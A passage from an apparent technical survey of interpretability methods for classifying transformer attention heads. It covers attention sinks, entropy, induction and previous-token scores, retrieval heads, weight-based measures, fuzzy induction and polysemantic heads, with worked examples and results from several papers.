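Dropping the first token may also not be enough. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, gave the sentences "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." to OLMo-7B, an open model without a BOS token. By the end of training, the first token and the full stops together received at least 90 per cent of the attention in layer 24, averaged over its heads. Removing only the first token would leave the full stops in the calculation and make some heads appear to specialise in punctuation. Cunningham and Muça Cirone report that Qwen3-8B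 and DeepSeek-7B also have several sinks.

Removing the most-attended token would not solve this, because it would also remove the real targets of selective heads. So the test for a sink has to use something other than the attention row under study. In their token-removal experiments, Cunningham and Muça Cirone treat a token as a sink if the cosine similarity between its vector and that of BOS exceeds 0.95, meaning the two vectors point in almost the same direction.

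Some newer models give heads another way to do nothing. Fu and colleagues explain that OpenAI's GPT-OSS adds a learned number to the softmax's denominator. This acts as an extra key with no value vector, so the weights on the real tokens can sum to less than 1, and anyone computing entropy has to decide whether to count the extra key. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next instead multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. Its attention rows still sum to 1, but a gate near 0 can make a head idle even if its entropy is high and it puts little weight on the first token.

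Fu and colleagues find no first-token sink in either model. The same remedy worked less well in a test described in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), where the first token remained the dominant sink in some heads even with a GPT-OSS-style sink. The weight on the first token is therefore worth measuring even in a model designed to work without a first-token sink.

### Heads that switch on and off

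A head that attends mainly to a sink may still be useful, because it may become active on particular inputs. Guo and colleagues call a head dormant when it attends mainly to a sink and adds little to the residual stream, and active when it attends to relevant tokens and adds a lot. They first found this pattern in a model with one attention head and one MLP, trained on sequences of characters. For most characters in these sequences, the next character depended only on the current one, with probabilities taken from Shakespeare. After any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character was a copy of the one before the trigger. For example, "at" was followed by another "a".

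The trained head attended from each trigger to the character before it, and from every other position to BOS. Removing the head ruined the copying but didn't affect the other predictions, because the MLP made those by itself.

Guo and colleagues also explain how training produces the two phases. Where the MLP already predicts well, information from ordinary tokens makes the prediction worse, so training moves attention to a token with a small value vector. Once most queries attend to that token, training shrinks its value vector further, which makes it an even better place for unneeded attention. The process settles when all the non-trigger tokens have large and nearly equal scores for it.

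In this small model, the head's entropy is low both on a trigger, where its attention is concentrated on the previous character, and elsewhere, where it is concentrated on BOS. Someone who looked only at the entropy at each query could therefore miss the switch between these targets completely, though it would be obvious from the weight on BOS.

Large models contain similar heads. Ran-Milo describes one that Barbero and colleagues found in Gemma 7B, which responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to BOS. In layer 16 of Llama 2-7B, Guo and colleagues found a head that attends to a variety of tokens in computer code from GitHub but almost only to the first token in Wikipedia articles. Removing it clearly harmed the model's predictions on code and hardly changed them on Wikipedia. A researcher who tested this head only on Wikipedia articles would class it as a sink head. On a mixture of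 articles and code, its average entropy would depend on the proportion of code.

*From Rigid to Dynamic* calls a head rigid if its entropy stays at or below 0.00001 nats throughout a text, and dynamic otherwise. At that entropy, a single key holds more than 99.9999 per cent of the weight. The paper also found that some heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were rigid on one text and dynamic on another, so it argues against sorting heads into fixed types in advance.

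The two labels depend only on a head's highest entropy, so a head with a constant entropy of 2 nats would count as dynamic even though its entropy never varies. The comparison between texts also used a compressed attention matrix, built from the largest and smallest entries of the queries and keys in each segment. As published, the algorithm for this matrix omits the usual division by √d_k, which would make its rows more concentrated than the model's real ones. The threshold therefore doesn't apply directly to ordinary attention rows.

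An average over queries hides all of this. Here are two invented heads, each measured at ten queries:

| | Steady head | Switching head |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.50 at all ten queries | 0.05 at eight, 2.30 at two |
| Mean entropy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Median entropy | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Weight on BOS | 0.02 at all ten queries | 0.99 at eight, 0.10 at two |

The steady head might be a previous-token head. The switching head does almost nothing at eight queries and spreads its attention over about ten tokens at the other two, so its entropy is not close to its mean of 0.50 at any query.

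Histograms of the entropy and the sink weight over queries would distinguish these two heads. But heads that do different jobs can also have the same histograms. For example, if apostrophes and opening brackets were equally common, a head that shifts attention away from the sink at apostrophes could have the same histograms as one that does so at opening brackets. Listing the query tokens at which the sink weight drops would distinguish these heads and often suggest what each one does.

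### Broad heads that summarise the text

Heads with the highest entropy are not necessarily idle, and a dormant head can have very low entropy. Several heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small spread their attention over much of the preceding text and depend only weakly on which tokens it contains. Together, six of these heads produce a summary of the text so far, which neurons in the same layer's MLP use to detect properties such as topic, language and sentiment.

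To see how this works, we can split the attention score for each key into a part that depends on its position and a part that depends on its token. The softmax exponentiates the sum of the two parts, which turns it into a product:

a_i = p_i c_i / Σ p_j c_j.

Here p_i is the weight that position i would get if only position mattered, and c_i is a factor that depends on the token at i and the query. The weights p_i sum to 1 and are called the positional kernel. The split is approximate because GPT-2 normalises its vectors before computing the scores, which mixes position with content, but replacing the true row with the approximate one typically moves only about 5 per cent of the attention.

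The denominator is an average of the content factors, weighted by the kernel. If the tokens were independent draws from a fixed distribution, the variance of this average would be Var(c) Σ p_j². Σ p_j² is the reciprocal of the kernel's effective number of tokens, so a broad kernel makes the denominator stable. For example, if the kernel were spread evenly over 100 tokens, the denominator's standard deviation would be a tenth of a single content factor's. Tokens in real texts are not independent, and the denominators of two of the six heads fluctuate more than the rest because those heads respond to how many keywords are nearby. Even so, the denominators are fairly stable within one kind of text.

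With a stable denominator, each token adds its own fixed contribution to the head's output, scaled by its position, and hardly affects what the others add. The result is a "bag of words", a summary that records which words have occurred recently but very little about their order. The six heads have similar kernels, so their summaries can be added together and treated as one.

The first layer's MLP has 3,072 neurons, and about 100 of them respond strongly to tokens in this combined summary. One neuron distinguishes British and other Commonwealth English from American English. The pound sign and words such as "UK", "favour" and "behaviour" raise its activation, while "color", "program" and "Texas" lower it. It works much like a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each word separately.

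A single word is weak evidence here, since an American text can mention the UK. A head that put 90 per cent of its attention on one word would give the neuron little more than one clue, whereas a broad head gives it dozens. High entropy is an advantage for this job, so it would be a poor reason to exclude the head from an analysis. The broad heads that Clark and colleagues found in BERT's lower layers may do something similar, but we can't tell from their entropy alone, because a head that averages the text without doing anything useful would have the same entropy.

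## Measures of which tokens receive attention

The simplest measure of where a head attends is how far away it attends on average. Other measures track how much it attends to a particular token, such as the previous one or an earlier copy of the current one. The most demanding measures compare a head's attention with a grammarian's annotations of the text.

### How far a head attends

For a query at position i, the average attention distance is Σ a_j |i − j|. In the running example, with the query at the second A of BOS A B C D A, the four heads have the same entropy but different average distances: 1.18 tokens for the previous-token head, 2.94 for the induction head, 3.82 for the duplicate-token head and 4.70 for the sink head.

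The average distance still doesn't identify which token a head attends to. A head that split its attention equally between BOS and D would have an average distance of 3, almost the same as the induction head's, without attending to B. The induction head's average distance would also vary from text to text, because it depends on how long ago the current token last occurred.

Distance has a more direct meaning in a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, trained small vision transformers on images cut into a grid of 8 by 8 patches. They left out the classification token, which has no place on the grid, and rescaled the remaining attention weights to sum to 1. They averaged the straight-line distance between each query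 patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by attention, and expressed it as a fraction of the grid's diagonal. A head that attends only to the query patch itself scores 0, and a head with uniform attention scores about 0.42.

They report normalised entropy alongside the average attention distance because a head with a short average distance may attend to one neighbouring patch or to many nearby ones. Similarly, a head with low entropy may attend to an adjacent patch or to one in the opposite corner of the image.

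Santiago Toledo and Martínez compared a plain training recipe with one that added three techniques, including CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the most local head had an average distance of 0.316 under the plain recipe and 0.008 under the full one. They trained with all eight combinations of the techniques and found that CutMix was responsible for the difference. The most local head's average distance was at most 0.024 in the runs with CutMix and at least 0.210 in the runs without it. They used one small model and one random seed per recipe, so the exact values are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain such a clear separation across eight runs.

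The grid spacing suggests that the head with an average distance of 0.008 attends mostly to the query patch itself, rather than to a few immediately adjacent patches as the paper describes. Adjacent patches are 0.101 apart on this scale, so an average distance of 0.008 leaves at most about 8 per cent of the weight for all other patches together. The head must therefore put more than 90 per cent on the query patch, and it gathers very little from the neighbourhood. A score for attention to the query's own patch would have shown this immediately.

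### Scores for particular tokens

Such a score is the average weight on whichever key a rule picks out. Let a_{t,j} be the weight from the query at position t to the key at position j, let x_t be the token at position t, and count positions from 0. The four most common scores are:

- First-token score: the average of a_{t,0} over all queries after the first.
- Previous-token score: the average of a_{t,t−1} over the same queries.
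- Duplicate-token score: the total weight on earlier positions j with x_j = x_t, averaged over the queries whose token has occurred before.
- Prefix-matching score: the total weight on positions j with x_{j−1} = x_t, where j − 1 is earlier than t, averaged over the same queries as the duplicate-token score.

For the single query at the second A, they separate the four heads completely:

| Head | First-token | Previous-token | Duplicate-token | Prefix-matching |
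|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink head | **0.90** | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Previous-token head | 0.02 | **0.90** | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Duplicate-token head | 0.02 | 0.02 | **0.90** | 0.02 |
| Induction head | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | **0.90** |

This works only because the four rules pick out four different keys. In the shorter sequence BOS A B A, B is both the token before the second A and the token after the first A, so a previous-token head and an induction head would both score 0.90 on both measures. A good test text therefore has to give each rule a different target.

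The previous-token score does not require repeated text, so researchers can compute it on any text. In BERT, Clark and colleagues found four heads that put more than half of their attention on the previous token. Five others put more than half on the next token, which is possible because BERT has no causal mask. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on random tokens and found that heads 4.11 and 2.2 had the highest previous-token scores, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head.

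### The test on repeated random tokens

The standard way to find induction heads is to run the model on a random sequence that occurs twice. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026), which looks for induction heads in a speech-recognition system, gives a typical version:

1. Draw N = 50 tokens at random from the model's vocabulary.
2. Build the input from BOS, the 50 tokens, and the same 50 tokens again in the same order.
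3. Run the model once and save each head's attention matrix, which has one attention row per query.
4. Find the right key for each query in the second copy. The i-th token of the second copy is at position N + i. The token that followed its earlier occurrence is at position i + 1, which is always N − 1 positions back.
5. Average the weights on these keys. Because the offset is constant, they lie on one diagonal of the matrix: PM = (1 / (N − 1)) Σ a_{t,t−N+1}, with t running from N + 1 to 2N − 1.
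6. Repeat this with new random tokens and average the results, in this case over 40 sequences.

With only four tokens, the input would be BOS A B C D A B C D. The score would be the average of the attention weights from the second A to the first B, from the second B to the first C, and from the second C to the first D. Each key is three positions before its query. The same run also gives the duplicate-token score, which is the average along the diagonal four positions back, the previous-token score, from the diagonal one position back, and the first-token score, from the first column.

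Olsson and colleagues test heads on random tokens because some heads attend to tokens that could plausibly come next, even if that continuation has not yet occurred. In ordinary text, for example, a head might attend from "Harry" to an earlier "Potter" because the two words often go together, whether or not "Harry" came before "Potter" in that text. In a random sequence, only the earlier copy makes one token a likelier continuation than another. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) gives the same reason and adds that random lists resemble the word lists in human memory experiments, which matters only for a comparison with people. However, the model never processes such text in normal use, so a head may behave differently on ordinary prose.

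The test sequences begin with a start token (BOS). Olsson and colleagues noticed that without one, some heads that matched prefixes on real text got unusually low scores. They don't explain why, but these heads may normally use the start token as a sink, so that removing it disturbs their attention.

### Why scores from different papers are hard to compare

The length of the repeated sequence varies widely between papers. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses 8 to 20 tokens, while *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses 1,000. A head with uniform attention would score about 0.09 on a sequence of 8 tokens, 0.014 on 50 tokens and 0.0007 on 1,000 tokens. A score of 0.09 is therefore no evidence of induction on an 8-token sequence, but on a 1,000-token sequence it is more than a hundred times the uniform score.

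The highest possible score also varies. Olsson and colleagues repeat 25 random tokens four times and average over all the matching entries in the attention matrix. Each token has one matching entry in the second copy, two in the third and three in the fourth. Each query's weights can't sum to more than 1, so these six entries have a total weight of at most 3. If every entry counts separately, as their description suggests, even a perfect induction head would score only 0.5.

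*Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) uses a different denominator, dividing the attention on all pairs of positions that satisfy the induction rule by the total attention. This definition works for any text, including text with irregular repetitions. But on a sequence with two copies, half of the total attention comes from the first copy, where nothing has repeated yet, so a perfect head would again score about 0.5.

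No natural threshold separates induction heads from the rest. Olsson and colleagues found a continuum of scores, though a clear subset of heads scored far above chance. Some researchers therefore select a fixed number of the highest-scoring heads. In GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues labelled previously unlabelled heads that ranked in the top ten for previous-token or induction scores. They also replaced head 0.10, one of the three duplicate-token heads that Wang and colleagues had identified, with head 0.5, which had the highest duplicate-token score. Comparing heads within one model, on one set of test sequences, avoids most of these problems, because a head's rank depends much less on the details of the test than its score does.

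### One name for two quantities

"Induction score" and "prefix-matching score" usually mean the same thing, the attention to the token after the earlier copy of the current token. *INTRYGUE* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) defines its induction score this way. But some papers define the score as attention to the earlier copy itself, which is the duplicate-token score in the table above. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) defines the prefix-matching score as the attention from the second A to the first A. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) gives both definitions in one paragraph, first as attention to tokens identical to the one about to be generated, and then as attention from each token to its previous occurrence.

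The two definitions differ by only one position, but this reverses the result. In the running example, the induction head scores 0.90 under the usual definition and 0.02 under the other, and the duplicate-token head shows the opposite pattern. Applying the second definition literally would therefore mislabel duplicate-token heads as induction heads. Such descriptions may only be loosely worded, and checking the offset in the code would show which definition was used. With a repeated sequence of N tokens, the offset should be N − 1 for induction and N for duplicates.

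Olsson and colleagues' definition has added to the confusion. It originally referred to tokens "preceded by the current token", which in BOS A B C D A correctly describes B. In September 2022 they changed this to tokens "followed by" the current token, which would describe BOS instead. The next sentence still says that the head attends to the token that induction would predict next, so they clearly mean B.

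*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) avoids the confusion by measuring both quantities under separate names. The induction score measures attention to the following token, and the anti-induction score measures attention to the same token.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) examines how Llama-2-7B copies words that span several tokens, such as "windowpane", which the model splits into "window", "p" and "ane". Just before the model copies the word, some heads attend to "window", the next token to copy, which follows the earlier copy of the current token. Others attend to "ane", the word's last token, and seem to copy the word's meaning as a whole. To find the second group, the paper places a multi-token word after a random sequence, repeats the sequence, and measures the attention from the last token of the repeated sequence to the last token of the word. These heads would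 score low on the usual prefix-matching measure, which counts only attention to the word's first token.

### Grammatical relations and the need for a baseline

Before induction heads were named, researchers compared attention with grammar. In a dependency analysis, every word except the main one depends on another word in the sentence, called its governor. In "the dog chased a cat", "the" depends on "dog" and "cat" depends on "chased". A head that consistently attends from each determiner to its noun in some sense identifies the relation between them.

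Clark and colleagues tested every head in BERT this way in 2019, on newspaper sentences with dependency annotations. BERT splits about 8 per cent of the words in these sentences into pieces, so they first converted attention between tokens into attention between words. They added up the weights on the pieces of an attended word and averaged the weights from the pieces of an attending word. For each word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction and counted how often it was correct. They tested predictions from the dependent word to its governor and from the governor to the dependent word.

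High accuracy alone would mean little, because many related words are neighbours. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with a fixed-offset baseline, which always guesses the word at a certain distance, such as the next word to the right. They used the best offset for each relation. The following results, in per cent, show how much the baseline matters:

| Relation | Best head | Best fixed offset |
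|---|---|---|
| Particle of a verb ("give **up**") | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| Determiner of a noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object of a verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Object of a preposition | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun modifying a noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |

The most accurate head beats its baseline by less than 8 points, while the best head for direct objects beats its baseline by almost 47. For nouns that modify nouns, the best of 144 heads does no better than a rule that always guesses the next word. A head that attends to the previous or next token could reach most of these baselines without sensitivity to grammar.

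No single head does well across all grammatical relations. The best one scored 34.5 per cent overall, compared with 26.3 per cent for always guessing the next word. Voita and colleagues used a similar baseline for their translation models that year, comparing each head with always guessing the most frequent relative position for the relation.

Some relations need a baseline other than a fixed offset. Clark and colleagues also tested whether heads attend from a mention of a person or thing to an earlier mention of the same one, which may be many words away. The best head was right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for guessing the nearest earlier mention with the same main word and 69 per cent for a simple set of rules. The 52 per cent baseline matters most here, because a duplicate-token head could achieve much of that accuracy just by matching repeated names.

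*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) accounts for distance by using "lift", which is a head's attention to a key divided by its average attention to keys at a similar distance. A lift of 1 means no preference. The paper reports that a key after a two-token match receives more than twice as much attention as a key after a one-token match, and a key after a three-token match receives still more. In the random-token test, only the first query in the second copy has a single-token match. By the tenth query, the match is ten tokens long. The test's score therefore describes how a head responds to long repetitions, and many heads probably respond less to the isolated repeats that are common in prose.

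### Retrieval in long texts

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, introduced a retrieval score to identify heads that find a relevant fact among thousands of tokens. They hide a sentence, the "needle", in a long text and ask the model a question that the sentence answers. A head gets credit for a needle token if the model generates that token in its answer while the head's largest attention weight is on the same token in the needle. The retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens for which the head gets credit, so credit for 6 tokens of a 10-token needle gives a score of 0.6.

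The retrieval score resembles prefix matching, because the head attends to the token that the model is about to produce. If the answer repeats the needle word for word, an ordinary induction head can score well once the model has produced the first few words. The retrieval score also counts copying when the words before the copied token differ, which a prefix-matching score would not. But it uses only the largest attention weight, so a head that puts 0.5 on BOS and 0.4 on the right token gets no credit, although it may be retrieving the information.

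Unlike a needle test, Bazarova and colleagues' method doesn't require anyone to know where the answer is, and it uses documents from realistic question-answering and summarisation tasks. They select the five heads with the highest induction scores on random tokens, then measure how idle these heads are while the model writes its response. For each head, they average the attention that each position in the text gets from the response tokens, and call the highest average the head's "sink rate". They allow the sink to be any token because they often saw heads attend to punctuation marks and brackets instead of the first token.

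The sink rate was higher for responses with invented content in all four settings compared, with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.74. This is a moderate signal, well short of what a user would need to trust a single answer. A low sink rate also shows only that the heads don't stay on one token. They could still be attending to the wrong passage instead of retrieving the right one.

### Measures read from the weights

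All the scores so far require running the model on some text, and a different text may give a different result. A few measures use only the model's parameters.

The best known concerns copying. We can write a head's OV circuit as a matrix from tokens to tokens, in which each entry is the amount by which attending to one token raises the logit of another. The diagonal entries then show how much each token raises its own logit. GPT-2 small has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so this matrix has 2.5 billion entries, but it has at most 64 non-zero eigenvalues, because the head's values have only 64 entries. The copying score is

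Σ λ_i / Σ |λ_i|,

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues. Their sum equals the sum of the diagonal, so the numerator is the total amount by which tokens raise their own logits. The score is 1 if all eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative. Eigenvalues of 3, 1 and −1, for example, would give 0.6.

Olsson and colleagues compared this with a copying score measured by running the model. They took a head's direct contribution to the logits on 25 random tokens, kept only the increases, and computed the share that went to the attended tokens. The two scores correlated well in small models without MLPs, which supports using the shortcut in those models. In larger models, MLPs can transform the token embeddings before a head reads them, so the matrix describes less of what the head does.

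They define an induction head as one with both a high prefix-matching score and a positive copying score. The second condition excludes a few heads in their models with more than 16 layers that matched prefixes well but lowered the logit of the attended token. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) applied thresholds for both properties to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and only 7 of its 1,024 heads met both.

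Prefix matching is harder to measure from the weights because an induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues combine the two heads' matrices and check whether the result favours matches between identical tokens. But they identify the previous-token heads by how those heads attend on an example text, so the measure still depends partly on text.

Yamagiwa and colleagues measure the connection between heads without using any text. In GPT-2 small, each head writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, and a later head's keys read from another. Their Projection Kernel is Σ cos² θ_i, where the θ_i are the 64 angles between the two subspaces. It is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular, 64 if they are identical, and about 5.3 on average for random ones. In a two-layer model, it was large for only two pairs of heads, each of the two strongest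 previous-token heads paired with the strongest induction head. An older measure, which also takes the size of the weights into account, clearly picked out only one of these pairs. The result is encouraging, but the researchers still needed scores from text to identify the previous-token and induction heads.

### How strongly a head can depend on position

A single number from the QK circuit can already narrow down the search for induction heads. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, derives it for models with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which most current open models use. RoPE rotates the entries of queries and keys in pairs, by an angle that depends on the token's position. The score before scaling then depends on the distance Δ between the two tokens:

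s = x_i^T W_Q^T R(Δ) W_K x_j,

where R(Δ) is the rotation. At Δ = 0 there is no rotation, and the matrix in the middle is G = W_Q^T W_K, which compares the two vectors regardless of distance. The rest, P(Δ) = W_Q^T [R(Δ) − I] W_K, is the change due to position. Bento's measure ρ is the relative size of this change,

ρ = average over Δ of ‖P(Δ)‖² / ‖G‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries and Δ takes the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the context length. If ρ is 0, the head's scores don't depend on position at any of these distances, whatever the input. Some pairs of entries rotate much more slowly than others, so a head that relies mostly on the slow ones will tend to have a low ρ.

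An induction head should have a low ρ, because it has to find the right token at any distance. Bento computed induction scores on repeated random sequences for every head in four models and compared them with ρ:

| Model | Rank correlation | Ten strongest induction heads are within |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
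| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

Bento concludes that a low ρ is necessary but not sufficient for induction, since ρ measures what a head's weights allow and not what the head does on a given input. A low ρ is clearly not sufficient, because about 300 of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads are in the lowest 30 per cent, and only ten of these are the induction heads in question. It is less certain that a low ρ is necessary. The evidence is a pattern in four models, all with RoPE and without bias terms in their attention, and the mathematical proof covers only the case where ρ is exactly 0.

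Bento's explanation also implies that ρ can't distinguish heads that match content in different ways. A duplicate-token head also has to find an earlier copy at any distance, so it should have a low ρ too. A researcher could use ρ to discard most of the heads in a large model, but would still have to test the rest on repeated tokens to find out which attend to the earlier copy and which to the token after it.

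## How token-based scores mislead

A head can score low on the repeated-token test and still depend heavily on distant text. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, an essay by a researcher who worked at Redwood Research, mentions such heads in GPT-2 small. A causal test replaced the distant text in one head's input with text from an unrelated document, then measured how much worse the model became at predictions that depend on context. Some heads were sensitive to this change despite having low induction scores. The finding appears in the author's reply to a comment, without head numbers or data. The author did not know what these heads do, so the heads may perform a looser kind of induction or something else.

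The essay's main argument suggests how token-based scores could mislead. Repetition is almost the only regularity in a repeated random sequence, so induction is one of the few strategies that help. A head that does something more elaborate on ordinary text may fall back on induction on such a sequence and get a high score. A head without this fallback gets a low score, however much it uses the context. For example, the six broad heads in GPT-2 small's first layer should score low, because a first-layer head cannot perform induction.

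A score computed on random tokens is easy to check by computing it on ordinary text too. If a head scores high only on random tokens, the score may reflect what the head does when the patterns it usually responds to are absent. A high score only on ordinary text may come from familiar word pairs.

### Heads that match by rhyme or meaning

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool for inspecting what a head does across a large body of text, and use it on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They find induction heads throughout the model. Those in early layers often copy after an exact token match, while those in middle layers match more loosely, which they call fuzzy induction.

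One of these heads responds to rhyme. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not occurred before. Other heads match translations, opposites, or kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". Some match the first item of one list with the first item of another. The induction score doesn't count any of these matches, because the tokens are not identical. Heads with high scores can also make such matches. Olsson and colleagues found heads that pass the random-token test and also match parts of a sentence with their translations in another language.

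To see what a fuzzy head matches, Luger and colleagues use QK attributions, a method that Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe in detail. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and many of them have a recognisable meaning, such as "this is a first name". The method then works as follows:

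1. Write the residual-stream vector at the query position as x_q = Σ f_i u_i + b + e_q. Here u_i is the direction of feature i, f_i is how active the feature is, b is a constant, and e_q is the error that the autoencoder leaves.
2. Write the vector at the key position in the same way, as x_k = Σ g_j u_j + b + e_k.
3. Insert both into the formula for the attention score and multiply out:

s = (1/√d_k) Σ_i Σ_j f_i g_j (u_i^T W_Q^T W_K u_j) + terms that contain b or an error.

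4. Sort the terms by size and read off the features in the largest ones.

Each term in the double sum is the amount that one query feature and one key feature jointly add to the score. As *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) explains, the part in brackets depends only on the model's weights. A researcher can therefore compute it for any pair of features without running the model on a text. Only the activations f_i and g_j depend on the text.

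In a head that matches exact tokens, the largest term should pair "the current token is X" with "the token after X". In the rhyming head, the largest term pairs an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV side copies the line break, as in ordinary induction, so only the matching that determines where the head attends is looser.

A head can also get a high exact-token score while responding to something more general than the exact token. Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the relevant heads attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally". The attributions show that these heads respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, although their attention pattern looks like textbook induction. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or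 uncle" features from the keys of the important heads, leaving the rest of the model's computation alone. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. They had to change between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads to get this effect, probably because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

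Exact and loose matching can also occur together. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", the attributions contain both the exact match on "Mary" and the looser match between names of aunts. The two matches contribute independently, and a single induction score cannot separate them.

The usual score also misses the heads that copy whole words. To find them, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* patches each head's output and checks whether this raises the probability of the second token of a word the model is about to copy. If it does, the head probably carries the whole word. In the four models tested, each with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, these heads overlapped little with the heads that copy single random tokens.

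Ablations support the distinction. In Llama-2-7B, ablating the word-copying heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at copying nonsense. Ablating the token-copying heads had nearly the opposite effect. With 32 of them removed, the model paraphrased a sentence that it should have repeated. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

### Induction heads with different strategies

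Heads that pass the exact-token test can still differ in when they attend. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, 5.1 and 5.5, and it was unclear why it has both. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) varied the number of matching tokens before the target. With one matching token, head 5.5 had an induction score of about 0.7, while head 5.1 scored less than 0.3. With two or more, head 5.1 also scored above 0.7.

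They then confirmed the difference on real text. In passages of the form "A B C … A B", where induction predicts C, they replaced the second A with a random token so that only B still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to C fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still averaged 0.43. The standard repeated-token test consists mostly of long matches, so both heads score high on it and appear redundant.

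A test with only two copies of a text also cannot show which earlier copy a head attends to most, because each query in the second copy has only one earlier copy to attend to. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row. In layer 15, head 1 attended mostly to the most recent repetition, head 6 to the first, and head 4 to all of them about equally. Head 7 also attended to all the repetitions, but spread its attention over the tokens around the expected one.

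When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the order of the tokens in the third repetition, heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to that repetition. In another test, they mixed three scrambled versions of the phrase. Head 7 first attended to the expected next tokens in all three versions, and later mostly to those in the version that matched the current one. These attention maps come from one phrase in one small model, so it is unclear how common such strategies are.

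*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a mechanism for this selectivity in Qwen2.5 models. Other heads first attend to the tokens before each position and write information about them at that position. The output of these heads can be used to decode whether the current token and its earlier occurrence come after the same tokens. Ablation experiments confirmed that the induction heads depend on this information to learn from the context.

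A high prefix-matching score therefore doesn't show how a head finds its target. Even in a two-layer model without MLPs, the textbook account of induction is incomplete. In that account, an induction head's queries and values come straight from the token embeddings, and its keys come from a previous-token head. Replacing everything outside this account with activations from unrelated text left the induction heads with only 35 per cent of their benefit to the model's predictions. Broadening the account so that queries and keys could draw on the last three tokens and on more of the first-layer heads preserved 86 per cent.

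### Heads with several behaviours

A label such as "previous-token head" can leave out some of what a head does. Across about 5 million attention rows, head 1.4 in a small four-layer transformer without MLPs most often attended to the last few tokens. But it also performs induction. In computer code, it attends from the line break and indentation before one line to those before an earlier, more deeply indented line.

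All three behaviours matter to the model. The next table shows what happened on prompts written to elicit each one, when the head attended only to BOS at the position where it normally shows the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Correct top prediction: normal → changed | Probability of correct token: normal → changed |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Deeper indentation | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
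| Previous token | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

The same change at other positions in these prompts had little effect. This answers part of an objection in the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), which points out that ablating a head with several roles shows that the head matters but not which role matters. Researchers can separate the roles with targeted prompts and changes at one position, but only once they know what the roles are.

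Kissane and colleagues looked for such roles in all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined output of the heads in each layer, so each feature direction consists of 12 blocks, one per head. To estimate how much of a feature each head writes, they divided the length of the head's block by the sum of all 12 lengths. For each head, they examined the ten features with the largest shares and judged whether these belonged together. They judged that all ten did for only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90 per cent of the heads are polysemantic, meaning that they do at least two different tasks.

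They checked one case without the autoencoder. Head 10.2 seemed both to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and to complete the random-looking endings of web links. On synthetic examples of each task, ablating this head increased the model's loss more than ablating any other head in layer 10.

The figure of 90 per cent depends on what counts as one task. All ten features of head 5.10 track the context of a passage, and the head counted as polysemantic because some of those contexts were unrelated, though "tracking context" could reasonably describe a single role. The figure could also be too low, since ten features may miss a head's rarer behaviours.

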